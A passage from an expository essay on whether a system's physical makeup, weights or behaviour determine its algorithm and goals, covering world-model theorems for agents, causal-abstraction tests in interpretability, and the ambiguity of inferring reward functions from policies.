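A loosely stated goal similarly leaves room for different behaviour. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, describe the computational-level goal of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, as maximising reward. They treat Q-learning, the algorithm DQN used, and an alternative called SARSA as two ways to achieve that goal. Q-learning rates each move by assuming that the best available move will follow, whereas SARSA uses the move the agent actually makes next, which is sometimes a random experiment.

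In a standard textbook example, an agent has to walk past a cliff. Q-learning finds the shortest route, along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off when it experiments. SARSA finds a longer and safer route. The task description "maximise reward" fits both algorithms, but "maximise the reward earned while still experimenting" favours SARSA in this case.

### Hardware, time and memory

Hardware further limits the choice of algorithm. Marr thought that nervous tissue suits parallel algorithms partly because of its wiring. An ordinary digital computer has about as many connections as logic gates, whereas a brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells.

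The best algorithm for a task also depends on the time and memory it uses. Resource-rational analysis, a method developed by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, looks for the algorithm that performs best after accounting for the resources needed to run it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe it as a way of using departures from the ideal solution to identify possible algorithms. Suppose someone estimates a distance by averaging n guesses, with an expected loss from error of 16/n and 1 unit of effort per guess. The total to minimise is 16/n + n, which is 17 for one guess, 8 for four and 10 for eight, so four guesses are best. If each guess takes 4 units of effort, two guesses are best, so the best way of doing the same task depends on how much effort each guess takes.

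Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, doubts that psychologists can work down from the task in this way, because he thinks theories at the computational level have too few constraints. When people don't behave as a rational model predicts, the theorist can change its assumptions about their goal or surroundings until it fits. The guessing example has this problem, because the theorist can make any number of guesses optimal by choosing the right penalty per guess. To test the model, we would need to measure that penalty separately.

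Love also argues that people fall short of the ideal for reasons other than limited capacity. In some decision tasks, more sophisticated thinking leads to worse choices, and the effects of ageing or brain disease are unlikely to result only from having less of a single resource. He prefers to start with a model of the algorithm and test it against response times and brain activity as well as choices. In one study, he and his colleagues fitted a learning model to people's choices as they sorted items into categories. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, followed the model's measure of how familiar each item was. His objections show how hard it is to infer an algorithm from the task and a guess about its costs, but the real costs may still narrow the choice of algorithm.

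### The training task

Ku and colleagues place a language model's training objective at the computational level, because people define it explicitly and so understand it better than the resulting network. The main objective is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues used this objective to predict that models would do better when the correct answer was a common piece of text, even on tasks where its frequency shouldn't matter.

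Ku and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. Its accuracy at decoding messages in a simple cipher was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely sequences of words. An ordinary counting procedure would be as accurate for 29 as for 30, so these results are evidence that GPT-4 did not simply run one.

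In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still somewhat more accurate when the answer or the task was common, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. GPT-4 and o1 are now old models, so we can't infer from these figures how often current ones make such mistakes. But the results show that a training task can recognisably affect what a system does, even after further training for a different purpose. We can't identify the algorithm from these results, because many different procedures could favour common answers.

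### What a general agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that anyone with access to the policy of an agent that can achieve many goals can work out how its environment behaves. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state. People also use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

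They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and probabilities that do not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. It takes its goal as an input, as the route-finder takes its target. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 80% of the time.

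The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on its environment. Suppose that a lift button works with probability 0.3 each time a robot presses it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then press the button ten times with at most r successes, or turn right first and then press it ten times with more than r successes. Once it has turned, it can't affect how often the button works, so it should choose the more likely result:

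| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left between r = 2 and r = 3. From these first moves, without seeing the robot press the button, we can infer that the median number of successes is 3, so the button works about three times in ten. A less capable agent's moves allow a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.4, the robot may turn either way when r = 2, because a 0.38 chance is more than 60% of 0.62. The switch could then come between r = 1 and r = 2, and we might estimate the probability as 0.2.

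In general, if the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must reflect its environment accurately if its guarantee extends to long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals about the very next state without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities.

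The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning that training one always involves its learning a world model. The theorem concerns the agent's policy, not its algorithm, and two agents with the same policy yield the same model however they choose their actions. One might store a transition probability, such as 0.3, and plan with it, while another might look up its actions in an enormous table of histories and goals in which that number appears nowhere. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model,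 not that the agent uses it to plan. A full table would be far too large for any real machine, which is a good reason to expect something more compact, but that reason is separate from the theorem.

### Extensions of the theorem

Researchers have since weakened several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. At 1/2, an agent could decide every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

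He also shows that simpler bets are enough for an agent that does not choose at random. We can ask the robot to bet on either one successful press or a run of failures. One success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.343, and four 0.240. A perfect agent will therefore bet on three failures over one success, but on one success over four failures. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the button works with a probability between about 0.28 and 0.32.

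In Cifuentes's extension to agents that cannot see the whole state, the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. For the goals in his proof, moving at random after the first bet is optimal. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying environment at all.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in the original theorem feel unnatural. They ask instead how much we can learn about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. If there are n states and m actions, and we start with no idea which environment the agent is in, the answer is exactly n log₂ m bits. With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies, and each is optimal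 in an eighth of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out seven-eighths of them, which is 3 bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, the figure is about 46 bits, far too few to give all 2,000 transition probabilities precisely. An agent with one goal can therefore act optimally even though its policy leaves most of its environment undetermined. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information takes inside the agent.

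Other work studies what an agent must keep in its memory, which comes closer to the algorithm. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) turns from the agent's policy to how its memory depends on its history. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers agents that cannot see the whole state and need to do well only on average over a set of prediction tasks. He proves that their memory must separate histories that call for clearly different bets. For example, if one robot has seen a button jam and another has seen it work, they can't be in the same memory state and both bet well on the next press. But the memory need not record differences that none of the tasks test.

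Nayebi shows that if agents also keep no unnecessary distinctions, any two nearly perfect agents must draw the same distinctions wherever these matter to their decisions. The agents may still encode those distinctions differently, as long as each code can be translated into the other without loss. These tasks can therefore fix what an agent's memory must distinguish without fixing how the memory represents it. Anderson's argument relied on the same freedom of representation.

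## Whether the device or the weights fix the algorithm

A fully specified algorithm fixes the function it computes, but researchers studying a brain or a trained network must first attribute an algorithm to its cells and their signals, or to its weights. The maker of a cash register can look up its design, but no programmer writes down a language model's algorithms in advance, because, as Ku and colleagues point out, the model acquires them in training. If two algorithms fitted the same device equally well, anyone arguing from the system's algorithm to its goals would first have to choose between them.

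The weights fix the network's program, but that program may contain billions of numbers. Researchers who look for a network's algorithm usually want a shorter procedure with meaningful steps, such as carrying a 1 in addition. They also want to know whether the network's computations implement that procedure or a different one with the same outputs.

### Whether every object runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's temperature and surroundings keep changing, so over four minutes it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can define A as the states the rock was in during the first and third minutes, and B as the states it was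 in during the second and fourth. The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton would. A similar definition works for any other automaton and any other object that changes.

John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern in the movements of the molecules in the wall behind him has the same structure as WordStar, a 1980s word processor, so by the usual definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. He concluded that observers assign computation to an object and that it is not part of the object's physics.

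The argument runs as follows:

1. An object runs an automaton if we can match the object's successive physical states with the automaton's successive states.
2. Any changing object goes through as many different physical states as we need, and we may group them however we like.
3. So any changing object runs any automaton.

If this were right, it would be true but uninformative that a brain runs some particular algorithm, because the skull would run it too.

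David Chalmers rejected the first premise in 1996. An automaton's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, a cash register that shows 7 for prices of 3 and 4 would have shown 8 for 3 and 5. Putnam's definition covers only the states the rock actually went through, so it does not determine what the rock would have done if it had started in B. Chalmers saw that following the rules in other circumstances is not enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial could do so for any automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore also required each separate variable in an algorithm to correspond to a separate part of the object, and the parts to affect each other as the algorithm's rules require. In a register that adds in columns, some part must hold the carry, and changing that part must change the next digit. Nothing in an ordinary wall has the organisation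 that WordStar requires.

Chalmers's reply greatly reduces the number of computations an object counts as running, but he accepted that an object can still run more than one.

### One device, two logic gates

The philosopher Oron Shagrir, whose work with Bechtel on Marr came up earlier, gives a harder case. A device takes two inputs, each of which is a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe it as a logic gate, we have to decide which voltages count as 1 and which as 0:

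| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If only high counts as 1, the device outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, which makes it an AND gate. If medium also counts as 1, the device outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input, including inputs the device never receives, so Chalmers's requirements do not rule out either.

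Even an ordinary AND gate becomes an OR gate if we swap the labels 0 and 1, but these could be two names for one pattern, because both descriptions divide the voltages at the same place. Shagrir's case is harder to dismiss in this way because its two descriptions divide the voltages at different places. Raising an input voltage from medium to high changes the input on one description but not on the other.

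An exact copy of the device would have the same table, so it too would be an AND gate on one grouping and an OR gate on the other. If a device can run two computations at once, this device fixes both. It underdetermines its computation only if there is a further fact about which gate it really is, and that fact can differ between exact copies. Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a fact.

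Piccinini looks for the answer in the wider mechanism. Suppose one copy is wired to a lamp that lights only at high voltage, and another to a lamp that lights at medium or high. The first copy works as an AND gate and the second as an OR gate, because the lamps respond to different groups of voltages. An engineer would probably settle the question this way, and the method relies only on physical facts. But one device might be wired to both lamps, and then the wiring wouldn't settle which gate it is. The same problem can arise for the machine as a whole if its final output has three levels and nothing inside the machine responds to them.

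Shagrir argues instead that the content of the voltages, meaning what they represent, determines which computation the device performs. If medium and high voltages both represent the presence of food, for example, the device computes OR. If Burge is right that content depends on the environment, two identical brains in different environments could be running different algorithms. Facts about a system's surroundings would then help to fix its algorithm, so we could not settle the algorithm first and then work up to Marr's computational level. People can also disagree about content, as they did over what the frog's retina detects.

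Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf argue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) that a system's physical dynamics often do not determine which function it computes. Someone who accepts this can still describe the device completely with the three-level table, from which both gates can be derived. But a neuroscientist who explains an animal's behaviour by saying that a cell computes AND would need a reason for choosing that description.

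The wider mechanism seems to give the best answer for a component inside a larger machine, because other components respond to its output. It works less well for a complete system whose output people interpret. In both cases the three-level table stays the same, so the dispute is about which of its coarser descriptions to use.

### Kripke on faulty machines

Saul Kripke raised another doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 would have given the same answers by computing quus. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person has been adding.

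Kripke argued that a machine's workings don't settle which function it computes, even if they determine what it would do with larger numbers. His first objection was that a real machine is finite. If a cash register accepts at most eight digits, its behaviour fits both addition and a function that agrees with addition up to eight digits but gives 5 for anything longer equally well. His second was that a real machine can break down. Suppose a register drops a carry whenever it overheats, so that 37 and 58 come to 85. We could say that it adds but has a fault, or that it correctly computes a function of two prices and a temperature. The physics of the register explains the 85 either way, but doesn't determine whether it is a mistake.

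When the overheated register drops a carry, it is not following the column method. Calling this a fault assumes that the register is supposed to follow that method, and Kripke argued that nothing in the machine settles whether it is. He thought the designer's intentions could settle it, but those are outside the machine.

Wright's account of function, which appeals to the register's history, leads to a similar answer. If we use that history to decide which outputs are errors, we are using part of the register's purpose to choose the algorithm. Two identical registers would still respond in the same way, so both would drop the carry at the same temperature.

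### Testing whether a network runs an algorithm

The review *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies Marr's levels to neural networks and reports that most interpretability research has focused on implementation, though some has begun to address algorithms. Attributing an algorithm to a network requires a test, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes one based on causal abstraction. Like Chalmers, Geiger and colleagues think a system runs an algorithm if its causal structure mirrors the algorithm's.

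Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether the first two objects match, then whether the second two match, and then whether those two results are the same.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that runs this algorithm on inputs of 0 and 1. For the first pair, one neuron subtracts the second input from the first, and another subtracts the first from the second. Each outputs 0 if its result is negative. Matching inputs make both neurons 0, and different inputs make one of them 1. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair. To test whether the first two neurons really hold the result of the first comparison, we can move their values from one run into another:

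1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on 0, 1, 0, 1. The first pair no longer matches, and its two neurons have the values 0 and 1.
3. Repeat the first run, but set those two neurons to 0 and 1.
4. According to the algorithm, neither pair should now count as matching, so the answer should be yes. The network does answer yes.

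In general, we need a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a map ω from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm. If i is a change, L is the network and H is the algorithm, the requirement is

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Changing the network, running it and translating the outcome should give the same result as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

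Trained networks seldom have a separate group of neurons for each variable. Two neurons might carry two variables jointly, so that the sum of their values depends on one variable and the difference on the other. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation of the network's states before the test. In a network trained on the matching task, rotating the axes along which researchers measured the neurons' activity was enough. So whether we can say a network runs an algorithm depends on which translations we allow.

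Geiger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a circuit that computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs. It also compares the first pair, but nothing uses the result. We can still define a variable for the second pair by whether the circuit's two results agree. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, the first comparison gives 1 and the final answer is 0, so they disagree, and the second pair doesn't match. On this translation, the one-step circuit runs the three-step algorithm. But changing one variable of the algorithm may correspond to replacing several of the circuit's rules, and Geiger and colleagues ask whether we should want to count this as running the algorithm.

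Kripke's problem about faults also arises here. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as matching. Strictly, it runs a more complicated algorithm with that exception built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to attribute the simple algorithm anyway. The larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simple algorithm may be more useful for prediction. We can say that the network has misrepresented the pair only if we attribute the simple algorithm to it.

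### Matching any algorithm to a network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction tells us nothing about which algorithm a network runs if we allow every possible translation. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer of the network.
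3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network already solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task passes the test. The second assumption ensures that a layer's state identifies the input, so a flexible enough translation can map that state to whatever values the algorithm's variables have for that input. After a swap, the translation has to map the new combination of values back to a state of the network. The third assumption ensures that some state leads to the output that the algorithm predicts, so the translation can map the new values to that state. Putnam had a similar freedom in grouping the states of a rock, but here the match must also hold when we swap values between runs.

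The fifth assumption limits the result. No translation can match an adding network with a sorting algorithm, because their outputs differ before anyone changes anything. The theorem still allows rival methods of adding to match the same network.

Sutter and colleagues measured how often a swap in the network produced the output that an algorithm predicted. On the matching task, rotations worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the comparisons were easier to find early in the network. This difference disappeared with more flexible translations, which achieved over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

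They also used the sentence task that Merullo and colleagues had given GPT-2 Medium, where the answer is the name of the person who receives something. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Of the language models they tested, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet flexible translations matched untrained models of every size to the algorithm perfectly. An untrained model cannot have been using the algorithm, so the match must have come from the translation.

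The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the translation it describes. For one algorithm on the matching task, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of translation, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of the translations they used. On the sentence task, the translations failed for names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest testing translations on new examples. They also suggest allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

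### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many explanations of the same network without such flexible translations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods give the same answer through different intermediate steps.

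The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly with the rest removed. They found 45,543 ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two particular algorithms and searched for ways of matching them to the network that passed the swapping test. They found 159, including matches for both algorithms.

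When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

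Many of these findings can be true together, just as a hospital can have two generators that could each power it. The circuits conflict only if each is claimed to be the one the network uses. An exact copy of the network would contain the same 85 circuits, so the weights fix which circuits work. The experiments show that the usual tests do not narrow the explanations to one, which makes the algorithm harder to recover.

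Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to solve this problem. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different algorithm just because its circuit has one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, with causal evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter. Researchers could also combine several kinds of test, or accept more than one explanation if each helps them predict and control the network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions.

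Papers from 2026 still treat this as a limitation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several maps between one network and one algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree when corresponding changes are made to both, even if we don't know where the network represents each variable.

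### A carry that the model may not use

According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), restricting researchers to linear translations does not remove the problem either. One of the paper's examples is Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024 that gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Other researchers had proposed that the model might use a variable that records whether to carry a 1. If so, we should be able to change that variable without changing anything else. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81.

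Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates, and could then produce the predicted answers. But when they examined the coordinates, they found two separate directions in the model's activity. One distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the other changed the answer by ten. The translation had connected them, much as someone who reads a thermometer and operates a light switch can make a lamp follow the temperature although no wire connects the two.

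They then removed both coordinates from the model's activity. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. The model therefore seems to barely rely on the two coordinates that the translation found. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model might also represent the carry in a way that this kind of translation cannot detect.

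An even clearer example used a rule that English does not have, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". The researchers looked for a variable that would make the model Pythia-1b follow this rule. They found one that passed the test, although a model that has learned English has no reason to use such a variable. They prove that this can happen with linear translations whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

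Researchers can sometimes detect these spurious variables. For the real English rule that gives "the key is" and "the keys are", one direction could both distinguish the inputs and control the verb. For the invented rule, the directions that did these two jobs were at right angles. So a successful swap is evidence that a network runs an algorithm, but researchers also need to check whether the network itself connects the direction that distinguishes the inputs to the one that controls the output.

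### How hard it is to find the algorithm

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as the right circuit, finding it might take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham study how much harder such searches get as networks grow. A network with 50 components has 2^50, or about a million billion, possible sets of components. Testing them all at a million sets per second would take about 36 years.

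Adolfi and colleagues prove that many searches of this kind, such as the search for a smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output, are NP-hard or worse. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. Several kinds of approximate answer are also hard to find. Unlike Rice's theorem, these results don't rule out an exhaustive search, which would eventually succeed on a finite network. They also concern the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to search.

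Some less ambitious searches are fast. Suppose we list a network's 1,000 components and add them to a circuit in order. The empty circuit doesn't reproduce the network's output and the full one does, so at some point adding a single component must turn a circuit that fails into one that works. We can find such a point with about ten tests by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. The resulting circuit fails without the last component added, though many of its other components may be unnecessary.

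In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers already understand this chip, so the study could test whether researchers would recognise the right explanation of it. Jonas and Kording could record and change the state of every transistor while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

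"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Each of 3,510 transistors was removed in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that only some of the games use, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The activity of some transistors was also closely related to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although that was not what they were for.

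Other methods found real features of the chip, including its clock signal, but together they fell far short of an engineer's understanding of how it processes information. The chip's wiring and stored program fix what it does, and Jonas and Kording's simulation could reproduce every step. Their tests were fairly crude, since they mostly checked whether a game would start. A researcher who already suspected that the chip contained an adder could have tested this by swapping a carry from one sum into another, but the list of *Donkey Kong* transistors would have given little reason to suspect it.

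## Goals attributed from behaviour

People attribute goals without knowing anything about algorithms. If a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, and runs to it again after someone has moved it, we say that the mouse wants the cheese. This description lets us predict where the mouse will go next, even though we have not looked inside it. On one influential view, to have a goal is to behave in ways that such descriptions let us predict well. A fully specified algorithm fixes a system's policy, and so would fix its goal if the policy did, but one policy usually fits many goals.

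### The intentional stance and the knowledge level

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, attribute beliefs and desires to it, and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. Someone playing against a chess program can assume that it wants to win, and so predict that it will recapture if its queen is taken, without reading its code. For Dennett, this predictive success justifies talk of the program's goals. We gain nothing by saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of a hill, because we can already predict from simple physics that it will roll down.

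The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed something similar in 1982. He placed a "knowledge level" above the level of a computer's program. At this level, we describe an agent only by its goals, its knowledge and the actions open to it. Newell connected these with the principle that an agent will choose an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. He recognised that such descriptions are incomplete, because they do not determine which action the agent will take when two would both achieve the goal.

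Neither account depends on how the system came about. A frog that formed by accident could want flies on either account, although its organs would have no purpose according to theories that base purpose on natural selection.

### Many rewards for one policy

AI researchers often describe an agent's goal by a reward function, and in "inverse reinforcement learning" they try to infer that function from the agent's behaviour. One obstacle, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000, is that a reward function that gives 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, since all policies earn the same. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) notes that the zero reward is consistent with every system whose outputs we treat as decisions.

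We could exclude the zero reward by requiring the observed policy to do better than the alternatives, but many rewards would remain. Suppose a robot can be in room A or room B, and at each step it either stays or moves to the other room. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The best policy is to move to B and stay there.

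Now give each room a number called a potential, 0 for A and 10 for B. To each reward, add 0.9 times the potential of the next room and subtract the potential of the current one:

| Move | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| B→B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| A→A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B→A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The old reward gives the robot 1 for every step spent going to B or staying there. The new one gives it 10 on arrival and nothing for staying, and subtracts 10 if it leaves. "Always go to B" is optimal under both rewards, although they look like different goals. Starting from A, this policy earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, under the old reward, and 10 at once under the new one. Switching rooms at every step, also starting from A, earns about 5.26 under both. Starting from B, every policy earns exactly 10 less under the new reward, so the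 best policy stays the same.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general formula. If R is a reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, γ is the discount and Φ is any potential, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, preserves the optimal policies in every environment. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. The only change to the total is −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

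The two rewards rank all policies from a given starting room in the same order, so they could be seen as expressing a single goal in different notations, as Celsius and Fahrenheit express one temperature. But we also can't use optimal behaviour to distinguish rewards that differ more seriously. If we change the old reward for leaving B from 0 to −4, leaving becomes much worse, but we would see no difference because the robot never leaves B anyway.

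An imperfect robot's behaviour would reveal more about its reward. Suppose it chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the most reward it could get by making that move and acting optimally afterwards. From B, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it stays about 73% of the time. If the reward for leaving is −4 instead of 0, leaving is worth 5, and the robot stays more than 99% of the time. The shaped reward still gives 73%, because it lowers both values by 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy with this kind of noise determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes that keep the average reward for each action the same.

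They find the same pattern when people compare pieces of behaviour. If a person never makes mistakes, their choices show only which piece is better, but if they make more mistakes when the values are close, their choices also show by how much. This assumes that researchers know the exact form of the noise and have unlimited data, so it describes the most they could learn in principle.

Two rewards with the same average in one environment can favour different actions in another. Suppose an action leads to a warm room or a cold one with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for warm and 6 for cold average 5, and so do rewards of 0 and 10. If the only alternative gives a reward of 3, an agent with either set of rewards should take the action. In another building, the same action leads to a warm room nine times out of ten. The averages become 4.2 and 1, so an agent with the second set should now choose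 the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whenever the probabilities change, a reward learned in the old environment can be wrong by any amount.

A full policy specifies what the agent does after every history, including those in which it discovers that it is in a new building. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments would therefore remove much of the ambiguity about its goals. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that this could narrow the possible reward functions to ones that differ only in harmless ways, such as having every reward doubled. But this works only if we already know that the agent is optimal.

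### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. They describe an agent by a reward and a "planner", which is any rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The robot that always goes to B could have any of these combinations:

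- a planner that maximises reward, with 1 for each move into B
- a planner that minimises reward, with −1 for each move into B
- a planner that goes to B whatever the reward, with 0 for everything
- a planner that goes to B whatever the reward, with 1 for each move into A

On the last description, the robot wants to be in A and always fails. This description is strange, but it fits everything the robot does. More observations will not rule it out, because we can define a planner that produces the robot's actual behaviour in every environment.

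It is natural to reply that we should choose the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this does not pick out the intended one:

1. Suppose that a program of 500 bits describes the planner and reward that we would consider correct.
2. Applying that planner to that reward gives the policy, so a slightly longer program describes the policy.
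3. A few more bits turn the policy into a planner that ignores its reward and always follows the policy. We can combine this planner with a reward of zero.
4. So the description on which the agent wants nothing is at most slightly longer than the correct one.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds only a few bits, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward from its opposite.

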